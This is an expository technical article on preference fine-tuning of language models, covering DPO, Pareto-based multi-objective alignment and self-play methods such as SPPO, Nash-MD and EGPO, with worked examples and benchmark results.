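# Self-play preference fine-tuning and direct multi-objective optimisation of language models

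## Preference fine-tuning, and what it means to have several objectives

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, usually, after supervised fine-tuning on examples of good responses. In this stage, the model learns from comparisons in which a judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that such judgements are often easier to collect than answers written by experts.

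However, a "better" response may be more helpful, less harmful, more concise or more faithful to its source, and improving one of these qualities can worsen another. Two lines of research change the preference stage in different ways. Self-play methods train a model to win comparisons against its own responses, with one judgement per comparison. Direct multi-objective methods score each quality, or *objective*, separately and aim for a model that does well on all of them. Both build on the same few formulas.

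### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. This distribution over responses is called a *policy*. A *preference pair* $(x, y_w, y_l)$ records a prompt, the response that won a comparison and the response that lost it. The judge can be a human annotator or another model, and *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls either one a *preference oracle*. Because judges disagree and are not always consistent, the basic quantity is the probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that the oracle prefers $y$ to $y'$.

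Most methods turn these verdicts into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score, or *reward*, of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is one point higher than the other's wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is three points higher wins 95%. Only the difference in rewards matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged.

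The model also requires preferences to form a consistent ranking, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. Human choices are sometimes circular, with C usually beating A, which is one reason for using self-play.

### Reward models, the KL penalty and DPO

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins by fitting a reward model $r_\phi$ to the preference pairs. Training minimises

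$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset of pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. The loss falls as the winner's score rises above the loser's. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\, y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

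where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part, and $\beta > 0$ sets the price of each unit. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this *KL penalty*. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, so a policy that wanders far away collects scores that mean little. A policy without the penalty may also collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

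This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the reward, and dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to one. Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards one point apart. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy chooses the better response 73% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of it choosing that response are about 22,000 to one.

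Computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible response, which is too expensive. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets round this with a change of variables. Solving the last formula for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Write $s_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for the shift in a response's log-probability between the reference model and the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$. With $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

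$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The average is over the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$. The score $s_\theta$ is positive for a response that training has made more likely and negative for one it has made less likely. The loss falls when the winner has gained more than the loser. A training step therefore pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, and pushes harder on pairs the policy still ranks incorrectly.

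DPO needs no separate reward model and samples no new responses during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the many methods derived from it into a taxonomy. Wu and colleagues point out that DPO still assumes a Bradley-Terry score, which is implicit in the policy. In this field, "reward-free" means that no separate reward model is trained.

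### One prompt, two rankings

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the conflict between objectives with the question "How to become a serial killer". Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while response B follows the instruction more completely and is better structured. B ranks higher on helpfulness and A on harmlessness, and neither ranking is a mistake. The annotators ranked each pair on the two qualities independently, so the same pair can appear in the data twice with opposite winners.

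The earlier paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) separated helpfulness and harmlessness in a different way, by collecting a dataset for each. Crowdworkers either asked a model for help and chose the more helpful response, or tried to provoke it and chose the more harmful one.

Objectives can also be merged before training starts. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) released 166,800 comparisons, some with separate verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness and others with one overall verdict, for which the annotator had to settle the trade-off. They fine-tuned three small models on each kind. All three did better on both qualities when tuned on separate verdicts. The newest model won 92.5% of harmlessness comparisons against its untuned version when tuned on separate verdicts, and 86.8% when tuned on overall verdicts.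 For the oldest, the gap on harmlessness was under half a percentage point. The runs with separate verdicts also used a different training algorithm, so the improvement may not be due to the labels alone.

The DPO loss makes the conflict in the serial-killer example precise. Let $u$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ when B counts as the winner, which is $\beta$ times the increase in the log of the ratio of B's probability to A's, relative to the reference model. The helpfulness loss on this pair is $-\log\sigma(u)$ and the harmlessness loss is $-\log\sigma(-u)$, so any change that lowers one raises the other. At the start of training, when $u = 0$, the two gradients (the directions in which each loss rises fastest) are equal and opposite, so adding them with equal weights gives no update.

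### Dominance, the Pareto front and Pareto critical points

When a policy has several scores, "best" is usually defined through *dominance*. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines dominance for losses $f_1,\dots,f_m$, one per objective. Parameters $\theta$ dominate parameters $\theta'$ if $f_i(\theta) \le f_i(\theta')$ for every objective $i$ and $f_j(\theta) < f_j(\theta')$ for at least one objective $j$. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy dominates it. The *Pareto front* is the set of score combinations that Pareto optimal policies reach.

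In an imaginary example, model P wins 70% of comparisons on helpfulness and 50% on harmlessness, Q wins 55% and 65%, and R wins 50% and 60%. Q dominates R because it scores higher on both objectives. Neither P nor Q dominates the other, so if these were the only models available, P and Q would make up the front, and the definition doesn't determine which of them to deploy.

The definition of dominance must require a strict improvement on at least one objective. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) omits this requirement and defines a policy as dominated whenever another is at least as good on every objective. Read literally, this would mean that two policies with identical scores dominate each other, and neither could be optimal.

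If the serial-killer pair is the only training data, every policy is Pareto optimal, because no change lowers both losses. Real training sets also contain prompts unrelated to safety, and a policy can improve on those without becoming more harmful. How much a policy can improve on all objectives at once depends on the data and the model.

Training in small steps cannot compare a policy with all others, so algorithms aim for a local condition. A point $\theta$ is *Pareto critical* if no direction $d$ satisfies $\nabla f_i(\theta)^\top d < 0$ for every $i$, meaning that no small step lowers all the losses at once, to first order. Equivalently, some weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$ that sum to one make the gradients cancel, $\sum_i \lambda_i \nabla f_i(\theta) = 0$. Pareto optimal points meet this condition, but so do many others. With a single objective, a Pareto critical point is any point where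 the gradient is zero, which can be a poor local minimum or even a peak. Chen and colleagues prove that their method converges to Pareto critical points, which may not be Pareto optimal.

### Scalarisation

*Scalarisation* turns several scores into one number. The common form is linear, and Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write it as

$$r(x,y,w) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w^{(m)}\, r^{(m)}(x,y)$$

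where $M$ is the number of objectives, $r^{(m)}$ is the reward for objective $m$ and $w^{(m)}$ is its weight; the weights are never negative and add up to one. If all of them are positive, a policy that maximises the expected value of this sum is Pareto optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have a larger sum. With a weight of zero the guarantee weakens, since the ignored objective might improve at no cost to the total.

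Weighted sums are still used. Lee, Cho and Park's own method, from October 2026, trains one model on exactly this reward, with the weights written into the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"), and during training it shifts towards the weightings on which the model does worst. A later section covers what a weighted sum can miss, but a more basic difficulty is knowing what a weight means. Agnihotri and colleagues ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply, and we can partly answer that with the serial-killer pair. With a weight of 0.6 on the helpfulness loss and 0.4 on the harmlessness loss, the sum is smallest where $\sigma(u) = 0.6$. The odds of B against A then rise, compared with the reference model, by a factor of $1.5^{1/\beta}$, which is 1.5 at $\beta = 1$ and about 58 at $\beta = 0.1$. The same weights can therefore produce a slight shift towards B or a near-total one, depending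 on $\beta$.

### Three meanings of "without scalarisation"

Authors who set out to avoid scalarisation do not all avoid the same thing. There are at least three claims here.

The mildest condition is that there is *no single reward model* whose score already blends the objectives. Dai and colleagues satisfy it by training a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmlessness, while Chen and colleagues satisfy it by training no reward model. Even a plain weighted sum of separately trained rewards meets this condition, so it doesn't rule out much.

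A method can also have *no weights fixed in advance*. Agnihotri and colleagues choose one primary objective and set a minimum for each of the others, and their algorithm finds multipliers that enforce the minimums. Someone still has to choose these minimums, just as they would have to choose weights.

The strictest claim is that no single number stands in for the objectives at any step of training. Neither Agnihotri and colleagues' method nor Dai and colleagues' meets it. For given multipliers, Agnihotri and colleagues' update scores each response by its preference probability on the primary objective plus a weighted sum of its preference probabilities on the others, a step they describe as maximising "scalarized preferences". In Dai and colleagues' method, each policy step minimises the expected cost times a multiplier, minus the expected reward. The multiplier changes during training, but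 each step still minimises a single quantity.

Chen and colleagues' method has no reward model and uses one DPO loss per objective, but the user sets the weights before training. Most methods meet only one or two of the three conditions, and later sections cover which ones each method meets. Whichever conditions a method meets, choosing a point on the front requires some further criterion, because dominance alone cannot decide between P and Q.

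### Why self-play and multiple objectives are not alternatives

Self-play changes what a response is compared with. Ordinary DPO takes its comparisons from a fixed dataset, where the losing response may be one the current policy would hardly ever produce. In Wu and colleagues' method, the policy generates new responses in each round, a preference model compares them, and training pushes the next version of the policy to beat the last. Each comparison still produces a single result, so if "better" includes both helpfulness and harmlessness, the preference model combines them.

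Multi-objective optimisation changes how many scores are kept without affecting where the responses come from. Chen and colleagues and Agnihotri and colleagues, for example, both work from fixed datasets. A developer can therefore use several objectives, self-play, or both. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues combined the two in *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021), two years before DPO appeared. They took the comparison game that underlies self-play, in which two players each put forward an option and the preferred option wins, and gave it a separate win rate for each criterion. They proved that weighting the criteria and solving the resulting single-score game is a special case of their framework, and that the framework has solutions that no choice of weights can recover. Their theory covers a finite list of options and their user study compared driving policies for autonomous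 cars, so they left applying the idea to language models to others.

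## How self-play trains a model against itself

Self-play methods treat preference fine-tuning as a game between two language models. Each model gives one response to the same prompt, and a preference oracle determines which response is better. The game is symmetric, so a copy of the model can play the other side.

### The comparison game and the von Neumann winner

Let $P(y \succ \pi \mid x)$ be the probability that response $y$ beats a random response from policy $\pi$, and let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the share of comparisons that $\pi$ wins against $\pi'$ on average over prompts. The two players' shares always add up to one, which makes this a *constant-sum* game. Its solution is

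$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The minimum finds the opponent that does best against $\pi$, and the maximum selects the policy that does best against its own strongest opponent. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, call this policy the *von Neumann winner*. It wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. When both players use it, neither gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

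A single best response may not exist. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset et al., 2024) gives the simplest case, in which response A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. A policy that always gives the same response loses every comparison with some other policy. However, a policy that gives each response a third of the time wins half of its comparisons against A, B or C, and therefore against any mixture of them.

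The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, shows that such a policy always exists when the set of responses is finite. Let $v$ be the largest share the first player can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. The second player has the same options, so it can also guarantee itself $v$, which leaves the first player with at most $1-v$. By the theorem, the most the first player can guarantee equals the least the second can hold it to, so $v = 1-v$ and $v$ is one half. This holds even if the responses don't form a ranking, but the probability that $y$ beats $y'$ and the probability that $y'$ beats $y$ must add up to one. A model judge that favours whichever response it reads first violates this condition, unless the developer averages its verdicts over both orders.

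Circular preferences can arise even when every judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A single judge that weighs several criteria can produce the same pattern (see the next section).

Social choice theorists call the von Neumann winner a *maximal lottery*. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that it is the only rule with two properties: if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, so would the combined group, and adding near-copies of an option doesn't distort the choice among the others. They also note that if preferences come from a reward, the von Neumann winner is the policy that maximises that reward. For a language model with Bradley-Terry preferences, this means always giving the highest-reward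 response. The game therefore gives a different result from reward maximisation only when preferences don't follow a ranking.

How often this happens with language models is less clear. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, report "non-transitive behavior" in their judge because one trained model did slightly worse than another against the untuned reference (winning about 70% to 72% of comparisons, compared with 73%) yet won 51% to 54% of direct comparisons between the two. But both models beat the reference, so the three results fit a single ranking and are weak evidence that the judge's preferences are circular.

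### From the game to a training loss

SPPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization), the method that Wu and colleagues introduced, starts from a classical way of solving such games, the *multiplicative-weights update*. In round $t$, it multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with the response's win rate against the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\, e^{\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)}}{Z_t(x)}$$

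The step size $\eta$ sets how strongly the policy reacts to the win rate, and $Z_t(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the previous section's formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the win rate in place of the reward, last round's policy in place of the fixed reference model, and $\eta$ in place of $1/\beta$. Each round therefore maximises the win rate against the previous version, minus a KL penalty for moving away from it.

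Two players that start from the same policy and both follow this rule remain identical, so a single model can play both sides without a separate adversary.

Taking logarithms gives a condition for each response:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} = \eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t\mid x) - \log Z_t(x)$$

As in DPO, $Z_t(x)$ is too expensive to compute. DPO cancels it by taking the difference between two responses. Rosset and colleagues do the same with win rates, and so do Gao and colleagues in *REBEL* (2024). SPPO keeps a separate equation for each response and replaces $\log Z_t(x)$ with the constant $\eta/2$. The reason is that a policy's average win rate against itself is always exactly one half. If the individual win rates are also close to one half, or if $\eta$ is small, then $\log Z_t(x)$ is close to $\eta/2$. The training loss is the squared error in the resulting equation:

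$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \eta\left(\hat{P}(y\succ\pi_t\mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2\right]$$

A response that wins half the time has a target of zero, so the loss is lowest when the model leaves that response's probability unchanged. The target is $0.1\,\eta$ for a response that wins 60% of the time and $-0.1\,\eta$ for one that wins 40%.

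The hat on $\hat{P}$ marks an estimate. For each prompt, the current policy samples $K$ responses, and the oracle compares each one with all $K$, including itself, which counts as a tie. The average result is the response's estimated win rate. These comparisons take $K^2$ queries per prompt, or 25 for five responses. The developer then fits the model to these targets, and the fitted model generates the responses for the next round.

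Fitting each response separately also avoids a known weakness of DPO. Let $a$ be $\beta$ times the change in the winner's log-probability, and let $b$ be the same quantity for the loser. The DPO loss depends only on $a-b$, so it can decrease even when both responses become less likely, provided the loser's log-probability falls further. With one pair per prompt and the winner preferred with certainty, the SPPO loss is $(a-\tfrac12)^2 + (b+\tfrac12)^2$. The DPO loss is the same at $a=0.5$, $b=-0.5$ as at $a=-2$, $b=-3$, but the SPPO loss is 0 in the first case and 12.5 in the second.

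Wu and colleagues' convergence theorem concerns the *average policy* $\bar\pi_T$, which gives equal weight to the policies from all $T$ rounds. To sample from it, one would pick a round at random and let that round's model answer. The theorem bounds the *duality gap*:

$$\max_{\pi} P(\pi\succ\bar\pi_T) - \min_{\pi} P(\bar\pi_T\succ\pi) = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

The gap is zero exactly when $\bar\pi_T$ is a von Neumann winner. Because the game is symmetric, a gap of 0.1 means the best opponent wins 55% of comparisons. At this rate, making the gap ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many rounds. The theorem assumes that each round minimises the loss exactly, using the true $Z_t(x)$, and that $\eta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

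### One update by hand

The circle of A, B and C shows why the theorem is about the average. Suppose the current policy gives A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and the step size is 1. A ties with itself and beats B, so its win rate is $0.5\times0.5 + 0.3 = 0.55$. B's is $0.3\times0.5 + 0.2 = 0.35$, and C's is $0.2\times0.5 + 0.5 = 0.60$.

| Response | Probability now | Win rate | Probability × $e^{\text{win rate}}$ | New probability |
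|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.55 | 0.867 | 0.523 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.35 | 0.426 | 0.257 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.60 | 0.364 | 0.220 |

The products add up to 1.657, and dividing each by this sum gives the new probabilities. The logarithm of 1.657 is 0.505, so SPPO's constant of $\eta/2 = 0.5$ approximates it well here.

A's probability rises to 0.523, although it is already well above the one third it has at equilibrium, because A beats B and B is still common enough for A to gain from this. The new policy is also easier to beat than the old one. An opponent that always answers C wins 63% of comparisons against it, up from 60%.

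With further updates of the same size, A's share peaks at 0.53 and then falls. C takes the lead after six updates and peaks at 0.59, and B later peaks at 0.66. The policy circles the equilibrium and drifts further from it on each pass, so it never settles. But the deviations nearly cancel out over a full cycle. The average of the first 24 policies is about 0.31 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.33 for C. The best opponent wins only 52% of comparisons against this average, compared with 65% against the 24th policy alone.

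### SPPO's results in 2024

Wu and colleagues tested SPPO on two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, ignored the responses that came with them, and used a third of the prompts in each of three rounds. For each prompt, the policy generated five responses, which were scored with PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. PairRM scores pairs of responses directly, so its preferences don't have to form a ranking. Training used only the responses with the highest and lowest PairRM scores.

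Their main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's own. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, so the benchmark also reports a *length-controlled* win rate that corrects for this. Untuned Mistral scored 17.11% on this measure. The table gives the scores after each round of SPPO, DPO and IPO (identity preference optimisation), all of which Wu and colleagues ran with the same prompts and judge. IPO fits the difference between two responses' log-probabilities to a fixed target with a squared loss.

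| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length after round 3 (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.81% | 24.23% | 22.30% | 2,189 |
| IPO | 23.78% | 21.08% | 20.06% | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% | 2,163 |

Only SPPO improved in every round. Its lead over DPO depends on which DPO-trained model it is compared with, because one that the company Snorkel had already trained with three rounds of DPO and the same judge scored 26.39%. Llama-3 rose from 22.92% to 38.77% with SPPO, which put it above the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. An 8-billion-parameter model was probably not better than GPT-4 overall in 2024, so the ranking reflects the limits of AlpacaEval as much as the strength of SPPO.

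Other benchmarks moved less. Mistral's score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions on a ten-point scale, fell from 7.51 to 7.21 in the first round and ended at 7.59. Its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 65.74 to 66.75 by the second round, then fell to 66.40 in the third. These results also depend indirectly on human judgement, since PairRM was trained on human preference data.

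The convergence theorem explains little of this. It concerns the average model over many rounds with a small step size, whereas Wu and colleagues ran three rounds, evaluated each round's model separately, and set the step size $\eta$ to 1,000. At that setting, a response that wins 60% of the time has a target of 100 for the change in its log-probability. The experiments are better evidence that the squared loss works well than that three rounds of training find an equilibrium.

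### SPIN, SPO and Nash-MD

Several other methods have "self-play" in their name or use the same game, but they differ in what the model plays against and in who decides the winner.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) describes SPIN, which uses no judge and trains a model to tell human-written responses from those of its own previous version. For each prompt, a DPO-style loss treats the human response as the winner and the previous version's response as the loser. Training converges only when the model's responses have the same distribution as the human ones. SPIN therefore needs human responses instead of the judge that SPPO needs, and it cannot take a model past the quality of the human data. It is closer to imitation than to the comparison game, because the human response wins even when the model's is better.

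SPO, introduced by Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, does play the comparison game. It samples several attempts from the current policy and rewards each one by the share of the others it beats. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises this reward. The theory covers tasks with many successive decisions as well as single responses, and for single responses it leads to the same multiplicative-weights update as SPPO. The SPO and SPPO groups worked independently. Swamy and colleagues tested their method on robotics and game tasks, while SPPO contributed a simple loss that made the same idea practical for large language models.

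Nash-MD changes both the game and the opponent. Munos and colleagues, in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), add a KL penalty for each player, so that the payoff becomes

$$P_\beta(\pi\succ\pi') = P(\pi\succ\pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The equilibrium of this *regularised game* is no longer a von Neumann winner of the original game. An opponent can win more than half of its comparisons against the equilibrium policy, but only by diverging further from the reference model, and its win rate exceeds one half by at most $\beta$ times the extra divergence.

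Each round of Nash-MD first pulls the current policy part of the way back to the reference:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-\eta\beta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\eta\beta}$$

It then applies the multiplicative-weights update to this mixture, using win rates against it, which gives $\pi_{t+1} \propto \tilde\pi_t\, e^{\eta P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)}$. The pull damps the circling, and Munos and colleagues prove that the last policy itself converges. Sampling whole responses exactly from the mixture takes too much computation, so in practice implementations mix the two models' probabilities token by token.

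### Getting the last model to converge

A guarantee for the last policy is more useful to a developer than one for the average policy, because using the average requires storing a full copy of the model from every round. Zhou and colleagues therefore look for a method whose last policy converges quickly and whose updates a neural network can approximate closely.

EGPO measures each response's win rate against an estimate of the next policy. It gets this estimate by taking a trial step, $\pi_{t+1/2} \propto \tilde\pi_t\, e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}$. It then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using win rates against the trial policy: $\pi_{t+1} \propto \tilde\pi_t\, e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_{t+1/2})}$.

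To see the effect of the forecast in the example with A, B and C, we leave out the pull towards the reference. The trial step gives the policy (0.523, 0.257, 0.220). A wins 52% of comparisons against this policy, and C wins 63%. Applying these win rates to the original policy gives about (0.512, 0.259, 0.229), so A rises less than in the trial step and C rises more. The KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy falls from 0.070 to 0.066, whereas the ordinary update raises it to 0.075.

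Zhou and colleagues prove that, in the regularised game, each update multiplies the distance to equilibrium by a constant factor of $1-\eta\beta$. If this factor were 0.9, the distance would fall tenfold every 22 updates. Random errors in the win rates leave a residual distance but don't slow the approach. With a small enough $\beta$, the last policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the original game's equilibrium after a number of updates roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for SPPO's average policy.

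These rates come from a setting in which each response has its own adjustable parameter. They require the step size $\eta$ to be at most $1/(\beta + 2n + 1)$, where $n$ is the number of possible responses. For the three responses in the example, this allows a step size of almost 1/7. For a language model, $n$ is the number of texts it could write, so the permitted step would be too small to have any effect. The theory supports the design of the update but doesn't predict how quickly a real model will converge.

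EGPO also avoids a source of error in methods such as SPPO, which define each new policy as the exact minimum of a loss. In practice, developers take only a few gradient steps towards that minimum, and the resulting errors can build up over successive rounds. Zhou and colleagues show that an EGPO update is equivalent to two gradient steps on a version of the IPO loss, if the pairs of responses are sampled uniformly from all possible responses. Text sampled this way would be nonsense, so they approximate uniform sampling by sampling from the current model with high randomness.

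The experiments with EGPO used Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. EGPO's best models won about 77% of comparisons with the reference model, and Nash-MD's won about 73%. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat Nash-MD 53% to 56% of the time. The same fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter judge was used for both training and final evaluation, so these figures measure how well each method optimised for that judge's preferences. They don't show whether people would prefer the responses. An implementation of Nash-MD from a public software library won only 55% of comparisons with the reference model, so the choice of implementation mattered far more than the choice between Nash-MD and EGPO.

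Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, start from a simple procedure. The model samples two responses to a prompt, the judge picks a winner, and a gradient step raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. The step shrinks as the winner's lead in log-probability, measured relative to the reference model, approaches a target of $1/(2\beta)$ for that pair. They show that this is the same as running IPO on fresh samples.

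Because the model is its own opponent, the opponent changes with every training step, and a step that improves the policy against the current opponent may not help against the next one. Tiapkin and colleagues can prove convergence only when the KL penalty is strong enough to offset this change, and they warn that training may become unstable below that level. A developer who chooses a weaker penalty so that the model can learn more from the judge would lose the guarantee of convergence.

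Their remedy is the *proximal-point* method, which trains the model in stages. In each stage, one penalty keeps the model close to the reference model and a second keeps it close to a recent copy of itself. The second penalty makes each stage stable even if the first is weak. Before the next stage, the current model replaces the copy. As the stages converge, the difference between the model and the copy shrinks, so the second penalty fades and leaves the equilibrium unchanged. The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the stages with a running average of the model's past weights, which needs only one extra copy of the model.

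Tiapkin and colleagues' analysis covers policies with shared parameters, such as neural networks, and doesn't require uniform sampling. But they assume that the gradient is large whenever an opponent could exploit the policy, which rules out poor local optima. They verify this assumption for simple policies and a class of well-behaved parameterisations, but not for large language models.

### Keeping the policy near the reference model

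Convergence is useful only if the judge's preferences are good. SPPO penalises each round's policy for moving away from the previous round's policy, so by the third round no penalty directly keeps it close to the original model. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) argue that this is risky with a judge as small as PairRM, because a preference model, like a reward model, is reliable only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and training may exploit its errors elsewhere.

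Wu and colleagues' results are mixed on how well PairRM agrees with the GPT-4 judge. When they generated 16 answers from the final Mistral model and used PairRM to choose the best, the length-controlled win rate rose by another 3.6 points. PairRM's choices therefore still agreed with the GPT-4 judge's to a useful degree, and they concluded that the model had not over-optimised against PairRM. However, PairRM ranked the third-round IPO model above the third-round SPPO model, while the GPT-4 judge rated SPPO much higher. They attribute this to IPO's long answers, which exploit PairRM's bias towards length.

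RSPO adds a single term to the loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}} + \lambda R(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $R$ measures the distance from the original reference model and $\lambda$ sets its weight. $R$ is usually the *reverse* KL divergence, also used in the RLHF penalty, which is high when the policy writes things the reference would not. The *forward* KL divergence averages over the reference's responses and is high when the policy stops writing things the reference would. Nash-MD's mixture depends on the reverse form, so Nash-MD works only with that form, while RSPO allows either. Tang and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the corresponding regularised game, provided that training always uses fresh samples from the current policy.

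The extra term raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.5% to 35.4% for Mistral-7B and from 38.77% to 43.66% for Llama-3-8B. A Gemma model that already scored 50.54% gained only 1.3 points. Stronger forward KL regularisation shortened answers, reverse KL raised the raw win rate, and a combination of the two worked best for Mistral. The regularisers were tuned, so part of the gain may come from having more settings to tune. Still, Mistral improved by almost seven points when kept closer to its starting point, which suggests that SPPO had let it drift too far.

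### When the judge is too confident

A penalty for distance doesn't correct the judge's errors on responses close to the reference. In *S-SPPO* (2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues examined pairs of responses that mean almost the same thing. A well-calibrated judge would give each response a win rate near one half, but PairRM often gave one a win rate close to 0 or 1. These errors especially affect SPPO because its squared loss treats the estimated win rate as an exact target. A win rate near 0 or 1 produces as strong an update for two paraphrases as for a good answer and a bad one, so the model learns to reproduce incidental wording.

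Their correction shrinks the target towards one half as the responses become more similar:

$$\hat{P}_c = \tfrac12 + (1-S)\left(\hat{P}-\tfrac12\right)$$

Here $S$ is the similarity of the two responses according to a separate text-embedding model, from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for texts with the same meaning. If the judge gives a response a win rate of 0.95 and the similarity is 0.9, the corrected target is 0.545. A second term in the loss pushes the model's internal representations of the two responses apart to stop them from becoming the same. The corrected win rates of any two responses still add up to one, so the comparison game still has an equilibrium, although it may differ from the original one.

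With Llama-3-8B and a newer GPT-4 Turbo judge, SPPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.79%. Correcting only the targets raised this to 46.16%, adding only the term for internal representations raised it to 45.20%, and doing both raised it to 47.46%.

The evidence that overconfidence damages SPPO is weaker than Chen, Zhu and colleagues imply. They describe a "severe performance collapse" on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, but Llama-3's score fell only from 31.0 to 29.8 between the first and third rounds. Its MT-Bench score fell from 8.01 to 7.93 over the same rounds, while its AlpacaEval score rose in each round. Mistral's Arena-Hard score also rose in every round of SPPO.

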